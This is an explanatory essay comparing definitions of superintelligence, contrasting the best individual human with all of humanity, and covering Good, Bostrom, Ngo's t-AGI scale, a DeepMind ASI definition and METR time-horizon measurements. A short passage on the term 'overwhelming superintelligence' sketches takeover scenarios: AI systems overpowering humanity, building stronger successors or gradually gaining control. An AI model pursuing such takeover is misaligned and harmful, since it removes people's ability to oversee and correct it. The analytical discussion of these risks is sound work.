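# Superintelligence measured against the whole of human civilisation

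## What is being compared when a machine is compared with humanity

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, most often a machine, that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. "Human performance" can mean the performance of one person or of everyone together. Most definitions use one person, typically the best performer. More demanding definitions require a single system to match the economic or intellectual output of all humanity, some eight billion people with their firms, laboratories and libraries. A machine could meet the first standard and still produce only a small share of the world's output.

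### The individual as the measure

The best-known early definition comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Symbols make the comparison exact. Write *m(a)* for how well the machine performs an activity *a*, and *hᵢ(a)* for how well person *i* performs it. Good's condition is that, for every intellectual activity *a*,

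*m(a)* ≫ maxᵢ *hᵢ(a)*

The machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. No actual person meets this standard, since nobody is best at everything, but it still compares the machine with only one person in each activity. A whole-humanity standard would replace that person's score with *H(a)*, what all people achieve when they work on activity *a* together. For activities that divide up well, *H(a)* is far larger than the best individual's score.

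Good was already thinking in single brains three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a human baby, then, for a little more money, of the baby Newton. (Good's guess for the date was 1978.)

The 1965 paper's next inference depends on the choice of measure. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human designer. It could therefore design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993) reprinted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, including Good's condition that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it.

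Surpassing every individual designer is enough to design a better machine only if one designer could do the job alone. In the late 1990s a new computer chip took about 400 engineers, according to Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and a modern chip factory could cost more than $2 billion. Vinding makes the same objection in *When Machines Improve Machines*, arguing that new machines are produced by a large system, of which human ingenuity is only a part. A defender of Good can reply that software is easy to copy, so one ultraintelligent machine could become four hundred, or that "far surpass" allows a margin so wide that a single copy outdoes the whole team. Either reply may well be right about chips, but the argument then depends largely on the number of copies or the width of the margin, and Good's definition specifies neither.

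Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose work made "superintelligence" the standard term, continued to compare machines with individual humans. His 1998 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and it counts social skills and wisdom among them as well as creativity in science. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) again used "the best human brains" as the comparison and required the system to vastly outperform them in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, uses the looser phrase "the cognitive performance of humans". On its own, that phrase could refer to humans individually or collectively, though the earlier wordings favour the individual reading.

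Bostrom also considered groups and ruled them out. In 1998 he granted that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he said that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, you can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

The example is a little less decisive than it looks, because the community could appoint a spokesperson, although the conversation would then arguably be with the spokesperson. Similarly, an organisation can react at once when somebody has planned the reaction in advance. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the 2014 book, gives the example of the retailer Target, which can stop a thief from taking chewing gum as quickly as a person can protect their own, because an employee is standing there. The company's own cleverness went into the procedures and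 incentives that put the employee there, and that may have taken months or years.

In any case, the exclusion settles only whether a group of people *is* a superintelligence. It leaves open whether a superintelligence has to outdo such a group, and Bostrom's general definition contains no such requirement. (Bostrom's later division into speed, collective and quality superintelligence does admit systems made of many smaller minds.)

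### What no one person can build

No person could build an airliner alone. The work takes metallurgists, aerodynamicists, engine designers, programmers, machinists and test pilots, and even someone who had mastered all these trades would not live long enough to finish. A machine that did each job far better than the best human specialist, but one at a time and at roughly human speed, would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and, at least for the intellectual part of the work, Good's. An aircraft manufacturer would still deliver the airliner first, probably by decades. The manufacturer is itself a small part of a larger system, since it buys its metal and electricity from other firms and hires staff trained by others.

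The machine in this example has more *capability* than anyone in the factory but less *output* than the factory as a whole. Capability is what a system can do when set a task, whether or not anyone uses it at scale. Output is what it produces in a given time. A brilliant surgeon who operates once a year has high capability but low output.

For tasks that do not depend on one another, output per year is the number of copies at work times the number of tasks each copy finishes in a year. This simplifies real work, where some tasks can't start until others finish or materials arrive, but it shows where machines might gain on people. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that a new copy of a machine mind can start out with everything its predecessors knew. A human recruit first needs about twenty years of upbringing and schooling.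 Turning a given level of capability into output could therefore take far less time and effort in machines than in people, provided that the computers exist to run them.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out several rival positions on how a single AI would compare with the world economy. One holds that any single AI is "unlikely to be significant compared to an economy of seven-plus billion humans", and that for some time the world economy's research will do more to advance AI than any system's work on itself. Yudkowsky attributed this view, roughly and without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. The opposing position holds that an AI can reinvest what it gains in a larger and faster mind, which people have never been able to do with their own brains, and so it should grow much faster than humanity has. People on either side could agree about a machine's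 starting capability and still disagree about how much it would eventually produce.

### Kinds of output

Output can be economic or intellectual. *Economic* output is goods and services, which statisticians add up in money. *Intellectual* output, such as proofs, designs and discoveries, has no agreed unit. The two overlap, since a firm may sell a design, but an activity can produce much of one and little of the other. A mathematician who publishes a theorem free of charge adds little more than a salary to the national accounts, however valuable the theorem is. Conversely, much of what the world pays for is haulage, cooking, nursing and building, where thought is only part of the work.

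Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so a machine could satisfy it without doing any physical work. The 1962 essay proposed that the main machines design low-grade robots for that work. The robots' "brains" would be inside the main machines and stay in constant contact with their bodies. But this requires additional engineering, and somebody or something has to manufacture the robots.

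The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output, is a yearly flow. It adds up the value that producers contribute in twelve months, adjusted for taxes and subsidies on products, according to the notes to *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) in FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Humanity also has a stock of roads, instruments, institutions and written knowledge left by earlier generations. Matching a year of the flow is a much smaller feat than matching the stock. A machine that equalled all the world's research in 2026 would have matched only one year's work, and it would have had the results of every previous century to build on.

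Both people and machines build on inherited knowledge, which complicates any comparison between a machine and humanity. Newton would have achieved less without a library, and so would a machine that had never read anything. A fair comparison gives both sides the same access to what people already know and counts only what each adds.

### One mind or many

Comparing "one machine" with "many people" assumes that someone can count the machines. Good saw early that this might not be possible. He argued that machines would gain by communicating, and would do it better than human committees, which depend on slow speech. If the links were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Good imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge. But a footnote in the same essay suggests that a brain with too many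 neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. Good found other explanations for the limits of human intelligence more acceptable, but did not dismiss this one.

Later writers drew the boundary in different places. Under Bostrom's 1998 definition, "an ensemble of networked computers" could be a superintelligence but the scientific community could not, so a group of machines can count as one intellect even though a group of people may not. Vinge thought that a large computer network together with its users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Yudkowsky wrote of smarter-than-human "agencies" instead of "agents" specifically to include well-coordinated groups.

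When comparing output, it hardly matters whether a million linked copies of a machine count as one mind or a million, because they produce the same things either way. It matters a good deal when comparing capability, because a claim about capability is a claim that some particular thing can understand a problem or carry out a plan.

### The size of the yardstick

The human side of the comparison is easier to measure, at least in people and money. The UN (2024) put world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. For July 2026, the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, while the UN's projections, as restated in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), give 8.3 billion. This discrepancy does not affect any argument about superintelligence.

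Estimates of world output depend more heavily on method. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, gives $118.2 trillion for 2025 and forecasts $126.3 trillion for 2026, both at market exchange rates. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower price of the same goods in poorer countries, the April forecast for 2026 is $222.8 trillion. The figure for "all of humanity's economic output" can therefore differ by about three quarters depending on how currencies are converted.

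At market rates, world product is roughly $15,000 a year for each person alive, including children and pensioners. A machine as productive as ten thousand average people would add about $150 million a year. Equalling world product would take about 830,000 such machines, assuming the price of their work did not fall as the supply grew, which it probably would.

No comparable total exists for intellectual output, and the nearest substitute is a count of researchers. The world has on the order of ten million full-time researchers, or about one person in a thousand. This is a crude proxy because it counts a great discoverer the same as a routine tester, and it leaves out the engineers, doctors and craftspeople who discover things in the course of other work.

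The human side of the comparison also changes over time. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after inflation, and some of the growth in future years will come from AI. If people use a machine to produce more, the extra output is counted as humanity's. Anyone comparing a machine with humanity therefore has to name a year and decide whether the humans can use computers.

### Where artificial general intelligence fits

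Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as able as a single person across most cognitive tasks. It is a lower standard than superintelligence, which is also defined by comparison with an individual. At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The strongest systems are less dependable on open-ended research, where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one.

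People disagree about whether such systems already count as AGI, mostly over how their breadth and reliability compare with those of one competent adult. Resolving that disagreement would not tell us how the systems compare with humanity. If a machine were as able as one good researcher, it would take ten million copies running at human speed, or ten thousand running a thousand times faster, to match the world's research workforce in hours of thought. The copies would also need laboratories, and most experiments would not run a thousand times faster.

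## Definitions that take all of humanity as the measure

A definition that compares a machine with all of humanity has to specify how much time the people get, how well they cooperate and what tools they may use. The published definitions differ on these points, so a system could meet one definition but not another.

### From one expert to eight billion people

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested treating AGI as a continuous scale instead of a threshold. A system counts as a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. Ngo gave examples for six values of *t*.

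| Time *t* | Some tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a business deal, developing a new app |
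| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo confirmed in the discussion under the post that the machine may take any amount of time. He also set aside the question of how much computing power it may use, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's supply. The scale therefore measures which tasks a system can do and doesn't specify how much work it can produce.

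The scale stops at a year because Ngo thought that people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require the full context. One commenter objected that learning surgery or higher mathematics takes longer than that. A system that could practise every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave people with work to do. Another commenter said that an expert's instant answer may rest on months of earlier thought. He had once spent a month or two working out a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and afterwards he could immediately list the advantages and drawbacks of any design change. Ngo replied that working out the lidar is a one-month task, and that a fair test would set it as one. That seems right, but then anyone who applies the scale has to decide what the experts know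 before the task begins.

To describe systems beyond any individual, Ngo added a number of people, *n*. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. At that size there is only one group to beat, namely everybody. If *m(a)* is again the machine's performance on a task *a*, and *H(a)* is what all people achieve on it together, the condition is that

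*m(a)* > *H(a)*, with one year allowed for *H(a)*

and this presumably has to hold for most cognitive tasks, as in the single-expert version.

Extra people help more when they have more time. Eight billion people with one second can't exchange a word, so they do little better than whoever has the best snap answer. In a year they can divide up the work, build instruments and check one another's results. A (1 second, 8 billion)-AGI would therefore be far less capable than a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

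Ngo did not specify how well the eight billion people cooperate. The standard is far higher if they cooperate perfectly than if they cooperate as people really do, because disputes over leadership might then take up most of the year.

### Ten years with the tools of 2010

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), is more explicit about cooperation and tools. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The system is compared with the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire population, could hypothetically achieve. That result may come from one outstanding member or from a team of ideal size, and the system has to beat whichever is better. Genewein and colleagues set the standard this high partly to avoid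 deciding whether a million copies of a system are one mind or many.

Any standard based on human performance rises as better tools and education make people more capable. In the extreme case, no machine would ever meet the standard, because people could match any superintelligence by first building one of their own and then giving it the task.

Genewein and colleagues measure an ASI against a fixed human benchmark, an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI reliably outperforms such groups, and does so perhaps ten times faster or more. The date matters because they think a group starting with 2010 technology could not build an ASI within the decade.

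A group starting in 2010 could probably still build some AI. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo appeared in 2016, so a group that wanted to win at Go might well produce something similar in time. The ASI would then have to beat a strong Go program as well as the best human players. This is arguably fair, since making tools is a large part of how people solve problems, but it means that the ten-year allowance matters as much as the starting date.

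The two standards are hard to rank because the harder one to beat depends on the problem. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the group has 300,000 person-years for each problem, against eight billion under Ngo's standard. Ngo's crowd would be much harder to beat on a problem that divides easily. But if a problem needs a chain of two-year experiments, Ngo's crowd could not finish the first, while the smaller group could finish five in a row. Thirty thousand people are only about 0.3% of the world's ten million or so researchers, so the smaller group's standard uses a very large group chosen from all humanity and falls somewhat short of a whole-humanity standard.

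The report's general idea of intelligence comes from a measure devised by Shane Legg, one of its authors, and Marcus Hutter, another. The Legg-Hutter score of a system *π* is

*Υ(π)* = Σ 2^(−*K(μ)*) · *V(π, μ)*

where the sum runs over every task *μ* that a computer could in principle simulate, *V* is how well the system does on the task, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple tasks therefore count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide to what "more intelligent" means.

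An average across tasks is easier to raise than performance on virtually every task, because success on some tasks offsets failure on others. Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that an agent combining the AI abilities of that time would already outperform any person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity "seen as a single agent".

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it for two reasons. If people can keep amplifying their own abilities with AI, the standard may be far higher than the 2010 one. The name is also misleading, because even a machine that needed no help with its thinking would need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

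Yampolskiy reached a similar idea by a different argument. In his terminology, an AGI can learn anything that any agent can learn, so joining a person to one adds nothing, and the person becomes a "useless bottleneck". The person would indeed add no skills, but might still save time. A master carpenter who is better than an apprentice at everything still finishes the house sooner if the apprentice does the sanding. An AGI could be copied, however, and running another copy may take fewer resources than supervising a person.

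### Supplanting a civilisation

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building superintelligence, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines it as far surpassing human capabilities in all domains and "outperforming collective human expertise". Its advantage may lie in generality, quality, speed or some other measure. He writes that such systems could supplant companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

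At a minimum, Aguirre pictured many AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, running at a hundred times human speed with enormous memories and excellent coordination. He uses "full AGI" to mean a system that matches top experts at essentially every cognitive task, which no person does, and he compared its intelligence to that of a large collection of experts combined. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person, so a system could be well above their threshold for AGI and still fall short of Aguirre's.

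"Supplant" differs from "outperform". A machine could outperform a ministry without replacing anyone if the law required a minister's signature. It could also replace a call centre despite doing the job slightly worse, if it were cheap enough. Aguirre's description therefore combines a claim about capability with a forecast about what companies and governments would let machines do.

### Three ways to outdo everyone

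"Smarter than all of humanity" can mean at least three things. Under *equal total output*, the machine produces as much in a year as all people do. Under *beating the best joint effort*, it does every task better than people would if they all worked on nothing else. Under *human redundancy*, people cannot improve the machine's results by helping.

Imagine a billion machine workers, each as able as an average adult and eight times as fast. They could do the work of eight billion people and, with enough materials and robot bodies, might match the world's total output. But they could easily fail to prove a theorem that only a handful of living mathematicians can even follow. (How far a large number of ordinary minds can make up for the lack of an exceptional one is itself disputed.)

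A system could beat humanity's best joint effort on any single task without being able to do all of humanity's tasks at once. Such a system might work on one problem at a time and, whatever the problem, do better in a month than all of humanity could in a year. It would finish only twelve problems a year, while the world's researchers finished many lesser ones and everybody else grew food, drove buses and looked after children.

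The 2010 standard has the same gap. A machine that did 300,000 person-years of expert work in one year would meet the standard if its results were good enough. That is about 3% of the ten million person-years that the world's researchers work each year.

Human redundancy is the most demanding of the three in terms of quality. A team of people and a machine can always ignore the machine, so the team does at least as well as the people alone. If the machine alone does as well as the team, it also does at least as well as the people alone. The reverse does not follow, because a machine could be better than all the world's chemists at designing drugs and still improve when a chemist points out a mistake.

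If the measure is the quantity produced, human work would almost never be redundant. People who bake bread add to the total, however much the machine has baked, unless they use flour or electricity that the machine would have used better.

Ngo's definition and the one Genewein and colleagues adopted both compare the machine with humanity's best joint effort. Neither implies that the machine produces as much as the world does.

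### The dispute over the word

Some writers on AI risk want a separate name for a machine that is far smarter than humanity as a whole, and one of them has proposed *overwhelming superintelligence*. Proponents of a new name argue that people increasingly call a system superintelligent when it is extremely good at some tasks and poor at others. They expect attempts to preserve a popular word's meaning to fail, so they prefer to give the stronger idea a clumsy name that nobody will want to use for anything else.

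Critics replied that "superintelligence" already has the right meaning, and that careful writers shouldn't give it up to marketing. They argued that the name Superman does not suggest someone slightly stronger than the strongest man. They have a point about the connotation, but Good and Bostrom compared the machine with individuals, so the whole-humanity meaning was never the only established one.

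Other objections concerned the word "overwhelming". Whether a machine overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence. Humanity would probably use only a fraction of its abilities against any particular system, so a system could win even if it were less capable than humanity at full strength. Conquerors have taken over large parts of the world with only modest advantages over the people around them. Given enough resources, a moderately superhuman system might also build a much stronger successor, or many such systems might gradually gain control even if no single one was a threat. One critic preferred the term "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly.

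The proposer answered that the dependence on circumstances was partly deliberate, because people can reduce the danger either by limiting the machines or by making civilisation more robust. That is a reasonable defence of the word, but the whole-humanity standard is still a poor safety threshold, because a government that took no precautions until a machine met it could easily act too late.

### Where current systems fall on Ngo's scale

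In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. In the comments he guessed, "very haphazardly", that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months. At that rate, systems would be able to work coherently over several days in six or seven years. A commenter expected the growth to speed up instead.

The closest thing to a measurement of *t* is the *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, records how long the successful attempts take, and runs the models on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains,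 it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

*p(h)* = 1 / (1 + (*h*/*h*₅₀)^*β*)

where *h* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *h* equals *h*₅₀ the chance is one half, so *h*₅₀ is the time horizon.

For OpenAI's o3 model the horizon was around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. For software, the commenter who expected faster growth seems to have been right.

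This still does not make the best models 27-hour AGIs in Ngo's sense. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. In January, one of the measure's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a coffee-making horizon of about two minutes. Newer models have surely narrowed some of these gaps, but a single horizon can't describe a model's ability across all these kinds of tasks.

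Succeeding half the time is also different from beating most experts. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times skilled contractors who are new to the project, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the code.

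Most importantly, the time horizon does not account for the number of people, *n*. METR's tasks are self-contained jobs for one person, whereas most human projects that last months need collaboration. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. For the same reason, converting eight billion person-years into hours would not show how many doublings remain before models match humanity. At the present pace, models would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in a little over six doublings, or just under two years. They would then succeed half the time at software jobs that take one person a year, but how they compare with a coordinated group would still be unknown.

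The hours are uncertain too. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times hardly change under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. A tenfold increase in human time also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

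Current models rank lower on this measure when the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. After evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

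Today's systems probably belong beyond 1 day for software and mathematics, and a good deal lower for work that depends on judgement or eyesight. On a few problems, they have arguably passed a large *n* as well. For example, an AI system was the first to prove the local smoothing conjecture, which specialists had been trying to prove since 1991. But ten thousand mathematicians never worked on that conjecture full time, let alone eight billion people. *H(a)* is hypothetical for almost every hard problem, so a whole-humanity standard is difficult to test even after a machine has succeeded.

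### Testing "virtually all tasks"

Easy tasks are a good check on the words "virtually all", because the human score on them is known. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least one of several recent models had failed the original at least once and at least three of four people had solved it. A typical person needed about a minute per question, so the exam sits around the 1-minute mark on Ngo's scale.

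People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% across all the questions, and the top five all scored above 95%. These models do well compared with one person, even on questions chosen to be hard for earlier models.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for sixteen correct answers in all. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of families, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on four. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

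The consistency scores have no human equivalent, because each person answered each question only once. Someone who randomly got 9.2% of answers wrong would get sixteen in a row right only about a fifth of the time, so these scores are not evidence that the models are less reliable than an individual.

The result is different against a group. Because at least three of four people solved every original question, a panel of four that took a majority vote would have scored 100% on them. This follows from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, but it illustrates a general difficulty. When a task has a right answer and people can check one another's work, even a tiny group can be close to perfect, which leaves a machine little room to do more than tie or finish sooner. A definition that requires a machine to *outperform* humanity on virtually all tasks therefore has to count speed, as Genewein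 and colleagues do, or count ties as wins.

Vision accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic ones, where the models were nearly perfect. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

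The gap was much wider on tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best model solved 10.6% of 85 such problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have come out since, so the model's score is probably out of date, but it shows how badly a system that excelled at reasoning and code could do on something nearly everyone finds easy.

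Neither exam measures what share of all human tasks machines still fail, because *Humanity's First Exam* was designed to find failures and the other exam tests a known weakness. The share would also depend on how tasks are counted. For example, counting objects in a picture can be listed as one task, but it is also part of stocktaking, reading medical scans and driving a car.

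## Bostrom's collective superintelligence and cognitive superpowers

The whole-humanity definitions set a level of performance but don't specify what sort of system might reach it. Chapter 3 of Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, describes three forms such a system could take. It could be faster than a human mind, consist of a great many smaller minds, or be qualitatively better than a human mind. Chapter 6 lists six abilities that would give a system power over the rest of the world. For three of them, including economic productivity, the system has to exceed everyone else combined.

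### Three forms

A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because four hours would give it more than four years of thinking time. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

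The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. At the lower speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor. (Bostrom says several hours, but a cup falls a metre in less than half a second.) The mind would therefore prefer to work with digital objects. At a million times human speed, even light would seem slow. A message to the other side of the world would seem to take about as long as a flight there does for a person, so fast minds that work as a team might have to run in the same building.

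Bostrom defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, "vastly outstrips" every current cognitive system across a wide range of general domains. Firms, academic fields and countries are familiar but weaker forms of collective intelligence.

A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". This is hard to picture, so Bostrom approached it from below. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of them has complex language or makes long-term plans. Human brains seem to have something that neither size nor numbers can supply. Similarly, people born with amusia can't recognise a simple tune, although most of their other abilities are normal, which suggests that some talents need their own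 circuitry. Bostrom inferred that there may be talents no human has, and that a mind with a few of them could gain as much as our ancestors gained from language. (Vinge had earlier made a similar distinction between weak superhumanity, a human-like mind run faster, and strong superhumanity, a mind greater in kind.)

Each form suits different tasks. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. A collective does best when people can divide a task into parts and check each part separately, as in building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. It also does well when a task needs many different skills. Quality matters for problems whose parts depend on each other too much to solve one at a time, or that need concepts people can't form. Bostrom doubted, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of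 *In Search of Lost Time*.

*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, except that groups often have more varied knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try several approaches in turn. That seems right for thinking, but a fast mind with one body still couldn't do physical work in a thousand places at once.

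With unlimited memory and time, each of the three forms could in theory compute exactly what the others can, and so could an average person with enough paper. The forms differ only when memory and time are limited.

### Why present civilisation does not qualify

Write *P_S(d)* for how well a system *S* performs in a domain *d*. A collective superintelligence *C* has to satisfy

*P_C(d)* ≫ *P_S(d)* for every cognitive system *S* that exists now

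across many very general domains. Bostrom counts humankind as a whole among existing collective intelligences, so it is one of the systems *S*. It can't vastly outperform itself, which makes present civilisation the baseline and keeps it out of the category.

The other two forms have only to surpass a human mind. Civilisation does that too in most fields, but it does not count. Without some such rule, large firms and governments might qualify as well, and the word would no longer pick out anything new. (Some writers do call civilisation a superintelligence, because they compare it with a single person.)

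A collective can improve by gaining more or better members, or by organising them better. Bostrom thought that ordinary improvements, such as a better conference format, a 50% increase in world population, or a teaching method that fits a six-hour school day into four hours, would fall far short of the threshold for superintelligence. But world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. He wrote that, on that basis alone, one could regard humanity today as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Another invention as important as spoken language, or perhaps writing or printing, would take humanity over today's threshold. He did not think the internet had yet had so large an effect, though he noted that the earlier inventions took centuries or millennia to show theirs.

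"Vastly" therefore means much more than one and a half times, and perhaps about a thousand times, if it can be given a number at all.

The threshold also depends on the date of the baseline, which Bostrom fixed at the early twenty-first century. Suppose that civilisation in 2200 vastly outperforms today's through steady growth in population, education and instruments alone. It would then be a collective superintelligence, even if nobody alive at the time found it remarkable. If the baseline moved with the calendar, the same civilisation would be ordinary, and a machine could stop being superintelligent just because people had caught up. The objection is that the threshold can't be very important in either case. If something special happens when a machine reaches a certain level, it should also happen when an organisation does, and organisations have been improving for millennia without any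 obvious explosion.

The best answer is that the two baselines serve different purposes. A fixed date is useful for measuring growth, as constant prices are in economics. Questions of power depend on how a system compares with its contemporaries. A machine built in 2100 that could have overwhelmed the people of 2014 would be much less of a danger if the people of 2100 were its equals. Bostrom uses the fixed date in chapter 3 and the contemporary comparison in chapter 6. The objection does show that "collective superintelligence" means little without a specified date.

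Chapter 4 applies a similar standard to single machines. Bostrom defines a "civilization baseline" as the combined intellectual capability of all humanity at the time of writing, and reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly above it. By his definitions, a machine could therefore be a superintelligence well before it reached that baseline.

A collective superintelligence need not be wise. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology but took no precautions against its own destruction. It might collapse completely after a short burst of growth.

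### MegaEarth

Bostrom's illustration of a loosely integrated collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication and coordination technology and a million times our population. He supposed that a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre arises at least once for every 10 billion people. Earth had about seven billion people when he wrote, so the number of such geniuses alive on MegaEarth would be

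7 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 700,000

Starting from today's population, the figure would be about 830,000. By the same rule, the expected number of such geniuses on Earth in 2014 was 0.7, so if their births are random, there was about an even chance that nobody of that calibre was alive.

The planet is impossible, as Bostrom says in a note, because a solid body of that size would collapse under its own weight. At Earth's population density, its radius would be a thousand times Earth's, or about nine times the Sun's. A flight to the far side would take around two and a half years, and a phone signal would take more than a minute each way. Bostrom set the physics aside, which is fair in a thought experiment, but these delays are a real drawback of size. With our technology, the seven quadrillion inhabitants could still be much less well connected than we are.

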